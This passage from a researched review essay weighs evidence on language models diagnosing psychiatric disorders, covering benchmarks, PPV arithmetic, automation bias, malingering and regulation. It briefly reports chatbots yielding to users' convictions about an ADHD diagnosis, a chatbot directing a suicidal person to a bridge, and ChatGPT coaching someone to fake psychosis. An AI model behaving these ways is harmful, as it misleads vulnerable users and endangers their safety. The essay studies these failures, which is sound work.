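| Behavioural disorders that begin in childhood, including ADHD | 635 | 45% | 47% |

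Accuracy also rose with patient age. GPT-4.0 was right for 61% of patients aged 17 or under, 70% of those aged 18 to 35, 75% of those aged 36 to 59 and 79% of those aged 60 or over.

The result for substance use is much better than in Safe-Psych, which had only a handful of patients with disorders due to multiple drugs. If close answers count as correct, GPT-4.0 recognised 95% of the patients with substance use disorders, and 91% of its substance diagnoses were right. But this group, like Safe-Psych's, includes people who were simply dependent on alcohol, and Sun, Yu and colleagues did not report separately on patients with psychosis. They also scored only the main diagnosis, so a model would get full credit for answering "schizophrenia" alone for a man with schizophrenia who used methamphetamine every day.

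The patients in the sample were also easier to diagnose than those on a psychiatric ward. The researchers excluded 2,896 of the original 12,819 patients (23%) because their records were incomplete or their diagnoses unclear.

### Does the record already contain the answer?

Before giving the notes to the models, the researchers deleted only the names of the admission diagnoses, so drug names stayed in. Lithium mainly treats bipolar disorder, and clozapine mainly treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs. A model that knows this can name the diagnosis without reading the symptoms. Sun, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these two drugs may have inflated the scores in some groups. They also read a sample of right and wrong answers and found no phrase that consistently revealed the diagnosis.

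That check would catch a drug name but probably not a clinician's way of writing. Suppose a man tells the admitting psychiatrist that people at work keep talking about him. A psychiatrist who suspects schizophrenia may write "delusions of reference" and will then ask about voices. One who suspects social anxiety may write "fears that colleagues judge him". Either note leads the model toward the diagnosis the psychiatrist suspected. The discharge diagnosis came from the same hospital, so a model that picks up the psychiatrist's opinion will usually agree with the reference diagnosis, even when the psychiatrist was wrong.

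Three results fit the idea that the notes did a good deal of the work, though each has another explanation.

GPT-3.5 came within three percentage points of GPT-4.0, but GPT-4 was 26 points ahead on the board examination questions that Hanss and colleagues used. If the notes contained most of the answer, GPT-3.5's weaker reasoning would matter less. Errors in the discharge diagnoses would also narrow the gap.

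Accuracy was highest for the oldest patients. Sun, Yu and colleagues suggest this is because older patients have more stable symptoms and fuller records. Older patients' records are also more likely to mention a long-term drug. Teenagers most resemble undiagnosed patients because they have had less time to collect diagnoses and prescriptions. GPT-4.0 scored 61% on them.

GPT-4.0 did better on the Chinese notes than GPT-5.4, a much newer model, did on Safe-Psych. GPT-5.4 named the right ICD-10 category in 60% of the complete Romanian notes that it diagnosed, which is an easier standard than an exact match. The Chinese notes may have contained more hints of the diagnosis, or they may just have been more detailed.

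Researchers could test this directly by removing the drug names and running the models again. A better test would be to record some admission interviews and give a model the transcript in one run and the psychiatrist's note in another. The difference in accuracy would show how much of the diagnosis the psychiatrist had already made in writing the note.

The study also lacked a human comparison, as Sun, Yu and colleagues say, so it is hard to tell whether 72% is good. The admission diagnoses they deleted would have provided one with little extra work. GPT-4.0 would look mediocre if the admitting psychiatrists' diagnoses matched the discharge diagnoses 90% of the time, but as good as those psychiatrists, who had met the patients, if they matched 70% of the time.

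### Rating symptoms from an interview

Interview transcripts don't contain a note-writer's opinion. In July 2026, Esra Lenz and colleagues at the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim published *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, which used transcripts and found that clinicians inferred symptoms too readily, while models too often rated them as impossible to assess.

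An actor, briefed on each disorder but working without a script, played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in interviews of about half an hour each. The clinicians watched the recordings and the models read the transcripts. Both rated 100 symptoms as absent, present or not assessable. The symptoms came from the AMDP system, a checklist that psychiatrists use widely in German-speaking countries. Three senior psychiatrists who train others in the system agreed on the reference ratings.

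GPT-5.1 got 72% of the ratings right and the average clinician 68%. These ratings were of single symptoms, not diagnoses, as the institute's press release, idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, points out. The table's last column leaves out nine symptoms that a clinician has to see, such as restlessness or a face that shows little emotion.

| Interview | Average clinician | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 without the nine visible symptoms |
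|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% | 81% | 85% |
| Mania | 68% | 76% | 81% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% | 60% | 66% |

The four-point lead probably overstates the models' advantage. Lenz and colleagues tested ten models under several settings, then compared the best result with the average clinician's on the same three interviews, which favours a model that scored well by chance. The ten models together averaged 63% without the checklist's definitions and 61% with them. The clinicians were also mostly trainees, and the best of them scored 89% on the depression interview.

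The most common clinician rating was wrong on 69 of the 300 ratings (77% correct), while GPT-5.1's majority vote over three runs was wrong on 84. The clinicians did better when their ratings were combined, but few hospitals can ask 40 clinicians to watch the same interview.

GPT-5.1 rated the nine visible symptoms "not assessable" 63% of the time, which is sensible for a model that saw only text. In the schizophrenia interview it got none of the nine right. It also overused "not assessable" on the other symptoms, choosing it 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the clinicians' majority. In Safe-Psych, by contrast, GPT-5.4 diagnosed 70% of the notes that lacked enough information. The two studies used different models, but also different prompts. Lenz had the model rate each symptom separately, offered "not assessable" as an answer and told it to stick to the text. These instructions make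 missing information easier to notice than a request for a diagnosis does.

Because the model and the clinicians made different mistakes, the model might help settle disagreements between clinicians. Lenz and colleagues paired up clinicians who had watched the same interview and found that they disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings. Choosing between the two clinicians' ratings at random gave the right answer 41% to 46% of the time, depending on the interview. GPT-5.1 was right on 69% of the disputed ratings for depression, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia. A board-certified colleague did a little worse than the model on depression and mania and better on schizophrenia (59%), though only three such colleagues had rated the schizophrenia interview. The researchers calculated these results afterwards, and no clinician saw the model's rating, so the study can't show whether clinicians would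 have followed it when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong.

### Interviews with real people

A team from Oxford and King's College London tested whether 11 models could use 678 real interviews with 373 people to identify those at high risk of developing psychosis. According to the University of Oxford, the models, including the smaller ones, compared well with human researchers and did about equally well across age, gender, ethnicity and first language. Most of their errors came from treating everyday experiences as signs of illness.

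This result may differ from the Mannheim one because the tasks were different. To judge whether someone is at high risk of psychosis, a rater has to decide whether mild experiences, like hearing one's name called while falling asleep, count as symptoms. The Mannheim actor played people with full-blown illnesses. Counting too many mild experiences as symptoms matters a lot in a service for people at risk, because many of the people doctors refer turn out not to meet the criteria.

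Other work on real transcripts also addresses narrower questions than diagnosis. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) had models estimate symptom severity from interviews with 409 people already known to be at high risk of schizophrenia. The scale they chose normally requires a long structured interview, so clinics seldom use it.

In all of these studies a person trained to interview patients had decided what to ask.

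### When the model asks the questions

Wu and colleagues built WiseMind to conduct the interview itself. One language model follows the DSM-5 decision tree and chooses what to ask about next, and a second words the question kindly. The abstract gives an accuracy of 85.6% "across 1206 simulated conversations and 180 real user sessions", close to the 86% the researchers cite for human clinicians.

The accuracy figure comes only from the simulated conversations. In the 180 sessions with real users, the users were six evaluators with backgrounds in computing who were playing patients. Each retold a simulated patient's biography in their own words, then rated the system for helpfulness and empathy. Wu and colleagues report no diagnostic accuracy for these sessions.

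The 85.6% also seems to come from only 64 of the 1,206 conversations, one for each diagnosis in the system. It is the average of 87.5% for depressive disorders, 93.3% for bipolar disorders and 76% for anxiety disorders, which correspond exactly to 21 of 24, 14 of 15 and 19 of 25. The margins of error in the paper fit the same totals. The other conversations were probably for the rival systems and the versions of WiseMind with parts removed. With 64 conversations, the true accuracy could easily be nine points higher or lower. The 86% for clinicians comes from earlier publications, so no clinician interviewed these simulated patients.

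The simulated patients were also more consistent than real ones, who forget things, contradict themselves and change the subject. Wu and colleagues set the language model playing the patients to vary its answers very little, because at higher settings it made up symptoms. They tested some difficult behaviour separately, in 30 cases. WiseMind recovered in four of five conversations where the patient contradicted themselves, but in only three of five where the patient said very little. Quiet patients are common in psychiatry, since depression, fear and suspicion can all make people say little.

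Interviewing patients well seems to be harder for models than reading a finished account. In MentalHospital, Yang and colleagues' simulated hospital, GPT-5.5 covered 85% of the relevant material on the patient's main complaint but only 56% of the material on their mental state. The four other models compared covered between 23% and 31% overall. A model that asks thoroughly about low mood but not about voices or strange beliefs will describe the depression and miss the psychosis.

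In one study, *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, GPT interviewed people about themselves using the DSM-5 criteria, and the researchers compared its conclusions with the diagnoses that participants said a clinician had given them. GPT agreed with these diagnoses better than standard rating scales did for major depressive disorder, OCD, autism and bipolar disorder. For the other five conditions, including PTSD, ADHD and substance use disorder, there was no significant difference. GPT was less sensitive than the rating scales for generalised anxiety disorder and substance use disorder.

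The participants were real people, but the comparison favors the model more than it appears to. Someone who has had an OCD diagnosis for years has learned to describe their habits as compulsions, while someone who has never seen a psychiatrist may not have. The model was also compared with a rating scale, which is easier to outperform than a psychiatrist.

Some systems in development have a more modest aim. PhippsBot, which psychiatrist Jacob Taylor and colleagues are building at Johns Hopkins, collects information for the doctor and makes no decisions, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026). The Oxford and King's researchers have £2.4 million from the Wellcome foundation for ARIADNE, a voice system that would interview people who may be at risk of psychosis and write a report. A clinician would still see everyone. For tools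 like these, the ability to ask the right questions matters more than accuracy in diagnosing vignettes, and vignettes don't test that ability.

### What a camera adds

Most of the mental status examination consists of signs that the examiner observes. *From observation to evidence* lists the main exceptions as mood, the content of thought, and perception, which patients report themselves. A transcript therefore includes a patient's account of hearing voices but not his repeated glances at an empty corner.

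Researchers at UTHealth Houston and Yale have built a system that assesses patients from interviews, using their tone of voice and behaviour as well as their words. According to GeekWeek's *Psychiatra czy sztuczna inteligencja*, a Polish news report, the system pairs Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process sound and video, with the team's own software. It combines observations from several visits and writes a justification for its ratings. The researchers tested it on recordings of actors playing patients with schizophrenia, OCD and bipolar disorder of varying severity. Teams of psychiatrists at both universities rated the same simulated patients on ten aspects of mental state, including mood, speech, delusions and suicidal thoughts.

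The system's overall assessment came close to the psychiatrists', but it made mistakes on some individual aspects, including appearance and subtle movements. Video was supposed to add such details, so the result is more encouraging about assessing speech and thought than about observation. Using actors also makes the task less ambiguous. A patient's face may show little emotion because of schizophrenia, depression or the side effects of an antipsychotic, whereas an actor's does so because the case calls for it.

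None of these studies had a model interview new patients and then compared its diagnoses with those of clinicians who gave the same patients a structured diagnostic interview without knowing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues came closest in how they established the correct diagnoses, because clinicians gave every participant such an interview, but the models read conversations in which participants were not asked about their symptoms. A proper trial would recruit new patients as they arrived, include people who turn out to have no disorder, and vary whether the model or the clinician went first, because patients remember more the second time they tell their story.

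### People describing symptoms to a chatbot

The best evidence on members of the public comes from general medicine, not psychiatry specifically. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, is separate from the Oxford work on psychosis. The study randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked. Each participant read a short medical scenario, imagined being in it, and had to work out what the condition might be and whether to seek care.

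When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and they were no better than the control group at this or at choosing what to do next. Much of the models' accuracy was lost in conversation because users often left out important details and did not always accept the model's correct suggestions.

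Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated ones, and the simulated conversations did not predict how badly the conversations with real people would go. This is a reason to be cautious about WiseMind's 85.6% and every other score that depends on a language model playing the patient.

The loss could be larger or smaller in psychiatry. People know their own moods better than they know an imaginary headache, and they can keep talking for as long as they want. But they have to know which facts matter. Someone who is depressed now may remember a spring when they slept little and spent heavily as the last time they felt well, and see no reason to mention it. Someone in a psychotic episode may not think they have symptoms.

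### The same model in a clinic and in the general population

Even if a model kept its accuracy at every step, its diagnoses would be less trustworthy among people who are mostly well. Suppose a model looks for one disorder, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which means it correctly clears 95% of the people who don't have it. Its PPV then depends on the share of people who do:

PPV = (sensitivity × share with the disorder) ÷ (sensitivity × share with the disorder + (1 − specificity) × share without it)

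In a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have the disorder, the model finds 400 of them and wrongly diagnoses 25 of the other 500, so its PPV is 400 ÷ 425, or 94%. If only 50 of 1,000 people have the disorder, it finds 40 of them and wrongly diagnoses about 48 of the other 950, so its PPV is 46%.

| Share who have the disorder | Correct diagnoses per 1,000 people | Wrong diagnoses per 1,000 people | PPV |
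|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 15% | 120 | 43 | 74% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |

To reach a PPV of 90% when one person in 20 has the disorder, the model would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

In the Chinese hospital study, only eight of the 9,923 patients had autism or a related developmental disorder. GPT-4.0 recognised all eight, but only 31% of its diagnoses of these disorders were right, which means about 18 were wrong. Most of the wrongly diagnosed patients had ADHD or other behavioural disorders. The errors affected fewer than two in every thousand patients without autism or a related disorder, but they outnumbered the correct diagnoses because so few patients had these conditions.

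Vignettes give almost no information about specificity in healthy people, because nearly everyone in them is ill. In Sarma and colleagues' 106 vignettes, all but one of the patients were ill.

Although the PPV is low in the general population, a negative answer is more reliable there than in the clinic if the model's sensitivity stays the same. When one person in 20 has the disorder, only about 1% of the people the model clears have it, compared with 17% in the clinic. But sensitivity may well fall, because people with a disorder outside the clinic tend to have milder symptoms than those a doctor has referred.

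Doctors face the same problem and deal with it by testing again. A second positive result from a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise the PPV from 46% to 93%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Asking the same model twice doesn't meet that condition, because a model can repeat its mistakes, as GPT-4 did on some of Hanss's questions. An interview with a clinician who hasn't seen the model's answer comes much closer to meeting it.

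## Should diagnosis be reserved for trained humans?

Even if a model could diagnose as accurately as a psychiatrist, there might be good reasons not to let it. People who want to keep diagnosis for clinicians usually want either to ban software from telling anyone which disorder they have, or to let it suggest a diagnosis as long as a qualified person makes the final decision. A weaker position is that models need better tests, and that a model that passed them could diagnose alone.

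If an argument for reserving diagnosis for trained humans would no longer hold once models became much better, it is really an argument for testing the models.

### The patient is not in the room

A diagnosis depends partly on what a clinician sees and what relatives say, and a written account leaves most of that out. So a model that has only the text should not diagnose.

The same reasoning applies to humans. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association's ethics code has barred psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion on public figures they have not examined. The ban is called the Goldwater rule, after the presidential candidate whose mental fitness psychiatrists judged for a magazine in 1964.

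Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the work on DSM-IV, thinks humans also have an advantage that more data would not remove. Asked about chatbots as a source of diagnostic advice, he told Webb (2026), in *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, that evolution has made people "exquisitely good at sizing up people", while chatbots find patterns in past data and handle fast-moving crises badly. His examples are frightening, such as a chatbot telling a suicidal person where to find the nearest bridge, but they are failures to keep someone safe, which a chatbot could make even after a correct diagnosis. Meeting the patient doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis either. The emergency psychiatrists in New York saw their patients in person and still missed most of the drug-induced psychoses.

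Some models now take in speech and video as well as text, though researchers have mostly tested these models on actors. Software could also send questions to a patient's relatives, which clinicians often don't have time to do.

Christoph Correll, a psychiatrist at Zucker Hillside Hospital in New York, would use software to gather the facts before the clinician sees the patient. *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* (Correll, 2026) describes an interview that the patient completes at home with an avatar, then checks and corrects. The software would flag inconsistent answers, which might mean that the patient's thinking is too disordered for self-report and that a clinician should do the full interview.

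Correll says this plan would let clinicians concentrate on the areas where the patient reported problems, and that they might not need to go into drug use or trauma with someone who reported neither. This is risky because patients tend to understate their drug use. If the 24-year-old who hears voices told the avatar that he doesn't take drugs, the clinician might never ask about methamphetamine.

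Language models that diagnose from written cases can't observe the patient, which is a reason to test them better, with real patients and full recordings. It also justifies a rule now that is narrower than reserving diagnosis for trained humans: nobody should diagnose from text alone when a physical sign could change the answer. Delirium is the clearest case, because fluctuating attention is easy to miss in a transcript and the patient may need hospital treatment within hours.

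### There is no test to confirm the answer

No blood test or scan can settle most psychiatric diagnoses, so someone has to weigh the evidence, and people learn to do this through training and experience.

According to QOSHE's *Clinical Reasoning and the Debate Over Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2026), which reposts a column on his latest book, the Italian psychiatrist Giovanni Fava makes a version of this case, warning that simply ticking off DSM criteria leads to serious mistakes and too much medication. The criteria can give equal weight to very different symptoms, so a count treats a mild symptom much like a disabling one. For example, a patient who sleeps an hour less than usual and one who has not slept for four nights each get one tick for insomnia.

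Fava's complaint applies to clinicians as much as to software, since both use the same checklists. Frances and a co-author write in *Adapting Psychiatric Training to the Chatbot Revolution*, published in Psychiatric Times, that chatbots know the DSM criteria and treatment guidelines far better than any human. They want training programmes to spend less time on memorising and more on interviewing, ethical judgement and recognising patterns from experience.

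But trained clinicians may not be especially good at weighing evidence. Psychiatrists often disagree with one another, as the DSM-5 trials showed. Psychologists have compared clinicians with simple statistical rules for more than seventy years, and the clinicians have mostly done no better. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty such comparisons, and the rules matched or beat the clinicians in nearly all of them.

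In 1965 Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and asked whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic (an older term for anxiety and milder depressive disorders). The average clinician matched the hospital diagnosis 62% of the time, and the best clinician 67%. A formula that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others matched it 70% of the time.

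In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared medical and psychological predictions made by clinicians with those made by rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which counts against the view that their skill lies in interviewing.

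These results are better evidence for statistical rules than for language models, though. The rules in Grove's studies always gave the same answer for the same facts, and researchers had usually fitted them to known outcomes, such as whether a patient returned to hospital. A language model learns mostly from text, and its answers can change from one run to the next. In *CLIMB*, logistic regression did far better than GPT-5.6 at naming a patient's full set of conditions.

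Meehl also saw where a rule would fail. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that he broke his leg on Thursday, the observer should ignore the formula. Similar facts come up often in psychiatry, such as a new steroid prescription. Unlike a fixed formula, a language model can take them into account.

None of this is a reason to require a human, because whether trained judgement beats the alternatives is an empirical question. A fair test is difficult, since comparing a model's diagnoses with reference diagnoses set by psychiatrists cannot show that the model is better than psychiatrists. Researchers could instead have a model and a psychiatrist diagnose the same new patients, then check whose diagnoses better predicted outcomes over the next year, such as who recovered, relapsed or responded to treatment.

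### Someone has to answer for it

A diagnosis can lead to years of medication, detention in hospital or a disability payment. A person harmed by a mistaken diagnosis needs somebody who can explain it, reverse it and face consequences for it. A model cannot testify or lose a licence, so a human should make the diagnosis.

The law already reserves diagnosis for trained humans in some settings. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that, except in emergencies, a state may detain someone as mentally ill only on objective medical expertise. American disability rules require evidence from an "acceptable medical source", such as a licensed doctor or psychologist, to establish that a claimant has an impairment. Correll, whose company sells decision software, says of medication that "the AI shouldn't make the treatment decision ultimately."

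Companies could be liable for some mistakes. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. But a compensation claim can take years, and a patient on a locked ward needs someone who can reconsider the diagnosis within days.

Unlike the first two arguments, this one does not depend on how accurate the models are. It is the best case for having a human make the final decision. It doesn't support a ban on using models, because a clinician can consult one and still take responsibility for the diagnosis.

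The trouble is that the clinician may just sign. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, and there is good evidence of it in medicine:

- Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of decision software in 2012 and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.
- Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced the figures were 82% and 46%.
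- Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians written cases of depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Machine recommendations did not significantly improve their choices. Wrong recommendations made them worse when a simple explanation came with them.

The antidepressant study is the most relevant to psychiatry, and it suggests that having a model explain itself is not enough. All three studies predate the current models, and none tested psychiatric diagnosis, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

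Clinicians can also rely too little on an accurate tool. When Goldberg gave clinicians his formula's answers, their accuracy improved, but they would have done better still by always following the formula. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases from general medicine. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

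A person reviewing a model's diagnoses improves accuracy only if they correct more wrong diagnoses than they spoil. For example, if a model is right for 85 of 100 patients, and overruling it always turns a wrong diagnosis into a right one or the reverse, a reviewer who spoils 5 of the 85 right diagnoses must correct more than 5 of the 15 wrong ones to improve on the model alone.

| The reviewer overrules | Model's errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left, per 100 patients |
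|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 10% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones | 1.5 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 50% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones | 7.5 | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| 50% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones | 7.5 | 12.8 | 20.3 |

The second reviewer changes very little but is still held responsible for mistakes. The last reviewer catches as many errors as the third but does more harm than having no review.

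A hospital could reduce clinicians' deference to a model by requiring them to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested similar measures on people choosing healthier meals with AI advice, and found that the measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants liked the measures least, which suggests that busy clinicians might look for ways around them.

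Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Gavazzi (2026), in *The Illusion of Competence*, argues that AI tools can hide the erosion of a psychologist's judgement. Frances and his co-author give a plausible mechanism. Writing up an interview makes trainees face its contradictions and decide what matters, and they miss that practice when software writes the notes. The best-known evidence comes from Polish colonoscopy clinics, where doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of unassisted examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, and finding growths on a screen is a very different task from diagnosing depression.

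Correll has the opposite worry, that clinicians may not use the software. In his group's data on about 40,000 Mayo Clinic patients, those whose clinicians had made the choices the software now suggests did better. This result concerns treatment, not diagnosis, and it does not show that those choices caused the better outcomes, because clinicians who follow guidelines may have patients who are easier to treat.

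### A diagnosis changes the person who gets it

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying rocks, because people react to their labels. Someone who learns that they have a disorder may reinterpret their past, join a community of people with the same diagnosis and start to behave as they expect people with the disorder to behave. This can change what the disorder looks like, and experts then revise its description. Hacking called this a looping effect.

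One argument is that if a diagnosis is itself an intervention, only someone trained to judge its effects should give one. A psychiatrist can decide to wait, or explain to a grieving widower that he is not ill, whereas a chatbot answers whoever asks. In the ADHD study by Qin and colleagues, chatbots became more certain as users became more convinced, which shows how a feedback loop might start. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, add that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy.

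Hacking described the mechanism but did not conclude that diagnosis should be reserved for professionals, and one of his main examples, multiple personality, counts against doing so. Diagnoses of it rose steeply in North America in the 1970s and 1980s, and patients reported more and more personalities. Trained therapists made those diagnoses, and some taught their patients what to expect. Frances made a similar complaint about his own profession in Psychiatric Times (2025). He opposed a DSM-6, warning that wider diagnoses had led to overdiagnosis and drawn resources away from people with severe illness.

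The main reply is that many people would otherwise get no assessment. Frances cites World Health Organization estimates that a billion people need help with their mental health and a million clinicians are available to provide it, or 1,000 people per clinician. If every assessment took two hours, each clinician would need a full working year to assess them all once, leaving no time for treatment.

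Some people already use AI to diagnose themselves. The Professions Cloud's *When Clients Bring ChatGPT Diagnoses to Therapy* (2026) cites an American Psychological Association finding that 39% of psychologists have had clients who did this. Each of those psychologists may have had only a few such clients, so the figure doesn't show what share of clients use AI this way.

Whether an imperfect diagnosis is better than none depends on how much a correct one helps and how much a wrong one hurts. One model gave about 40 correct diagnoses for every 48 wrong ones when one person in 20 had the disorder. If those people would not otherwise have seen a clinician, the model does more good than harm only if a correct diagnosis helps more than 1.2 times as much as a wrong one hurts. That seems likely if the next step is a self-help course for depression, but unlikely if the diagnosis is schizophrenia.

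A chatbot can also help without naming a disorder. It could tell the bus driver that after an attack people often have unwanted memories and avoid reminders of it, that effective treatments exist, and that a doctor would want to know how long this has lasted. He would learn most of what he needs to get help. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive either a label or such a description, then compare what they do and how they see themselves months later.

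Frances would go further for some groups. He told Webb that people with severe mental illness, dementia, addictive tendencies or chronic social isolation should not use chatbot therapists until the chatbots are much safer. He still expects humans and chatbots to share assessment and diagnosis, and considers chatbots much safer as assistants than on their own. His exclusions would be hard to apply to diagnostic chatbots, because someone in a first psychotic episode usually doesn't know they belong to an excluded group.

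Looping effects are therefore a reason for a model to word its answer with restraint, and for a clinician to decide whether a label enters anyone's medical record. They don't justify banning models from diagnosing, since a clinician's label has the same effects.

### Patients can write the account to get the label

Some people malinger, meaning they fake or exaggerate symptoms for an outside reward such as compensation, medication or a lighter sentence. A model that reads a written account can rely only on what the writer reports, and the writer can use another model to help write it.

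Gershan, Schoenfeld and Grabb (2025), in *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering*, tested how well ChatGPT could help a malingerer. In February 2024 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 15 questions about psychosis, malingering and the insanity defence, five times each. Three forensic psychiatrists each rated the 75 answers. Of the 225 ratings, 80% were "accurate", 14% "partially accurate" and 6% "inaccurate". One psychiatrist gave 11 of the 13 "inaccurate" ratings, so some of the errors may reflect that psychiatrist's standards. The psychiatrists agreed most on answers about how typical psychotic symptoms differ from unusual ones, which is what a malingerer most needs to know.

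The researchers then asked eight harder questions, including requests for help faking a psychotic illness to avoid legal consequences. They concluded that ChatGPT could turn its knowledge into practical guidance. However, they did not score these answers or test whether they could help someone deceive an examiner. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT can offer such coaching, but not whether the coaching works.

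Clinicians are also easy to fool. In a 2002 study, Edward Hickling and colleagues sent actors to a clinic for survivors of road accidents, where experienced clinicians failed to recognise that they were faking PTSD. A more famous but weaker example is David Rosenhan's 1973 paper, which reported that eight healthy people got into 12 psychiatric hospitals by claiming to hear voices, and that nearly all were diagnosed with schizophrenia. The journalist Susannah Cahalan has since found serious reasons to doubt that he reported the study honestly. Gershan and colleagues themselves describe accurate detection of faking as "highly elusive", and add that someone can have real symptoms and still exaggerate them.

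A language model gives malingerers unlimited practice, which a clinician doesn't. Suppose an invented account has a 10% chance of getting the desired diagnosis on each attempt. Someone who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If a benefits office used a publicly available model, applicants could rehearse on the same model at home until they had an account that worked.

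Clinicians usually guard against faked symptoms by checking records, talking to relatives, observing the person over several days, and giving structured tests that include symptoms real patients rarely report. A program could score those tests as well as a person could. For a court or a benefits office, the risk of faking supports having a human make the final decision, based on evidence the person being assessed did not write. This argument is much weaker when someone consults a chatbot privately, because a person who lies to it mostly misleads themselves.

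### What the rules say now

American and European rules depend mainly on what a company says its product is for. The table shows how three kinds of software compare.

| Software | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | European Union | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot that a user asks for a diagnosis | Probably not a medical device, because its maker does not offer it for diagnosis | Probably not a medical device, for the same reason | Probably outside the law unless its maker offers it as therapy |
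| A product sold to the public to diagnose depression | A medical device that needs authorisation | A medical device that an independent body must assess | Illegal unless a licensed professional conducts the service |
| Software that suggests diagnoses to a clinician | Can be exempt if the clinician can check the basis for each suggestion | A medical device that an independent body must assess | Limited to a supporting role |

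#### The United States

The FDA has not authorised any chatbot to diagnose a mental disorder. Moen, who writes for the app maker Veisund, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in September 2026 (*Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, 2026). None was a generative AI product (one that creates text or other content, as chatbots do) for a mental health condition.

The FDA put the question of diagnosis to its advisers in November 2025. Its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the products under discussion as those intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The committee considered a hypothetical over-the-counter product that would diagnose and treat depression in people no clinician had diagnosed. According to Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, the members agreed that this carried a substantially greater risk. They said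 that diagnosis requires ruling out other conditions, assessing severity and detecting suicidality, none of which current AI systems can do reliably. Any future approval would require very strict testing: close agreement with clinicians, validated ways of ruling out other disorders, and extensive randomised trials.

The FDA issued two relevant guidance documents in January 2026. Under the first, an app that promises to reduce stress is a general wellness product, while one that claims to diagnose autism is not. The second covers decision-support software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software for health professionals from device rules, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that makes recommendations to patients does not qualify. The FDA would also count a program as a device if, for example, it ranked depression treatments for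 a clinician without showing the studies behind them. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images or signals. A tool that reads a patient's notes might therefore escape regulation, but adding analysis of the patient's face and voice to answer the argument about observation might make it a regulated device.

The FDA has authorised AI aids for diagnosing autism, which it reviews under neurology. Cognoa's device, authorised in 2021, may assist a clinician but not diagnose on its own. In its main study of 425 children, it gave no result for 68%, an unusually high share for a diagnostic product, but the FDA still authorised it. Among the rest, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 79%.

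In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Its discussion paper would rank these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Products for patients might need tighter controls, because lay users are less able to spot mistakes. The paper also suggests assessing a model's competence in a way modelled on doctors' training. Regulators would then judge a diagnostician by the examinations it has passed rather than by whether it is human. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

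Meanwhile, an FDA pilot programme called TEMPO exempts selected digital devices from some requirements while their makers collect data on real patients (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (Yesil Science, 2026) lists two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, among four participants.

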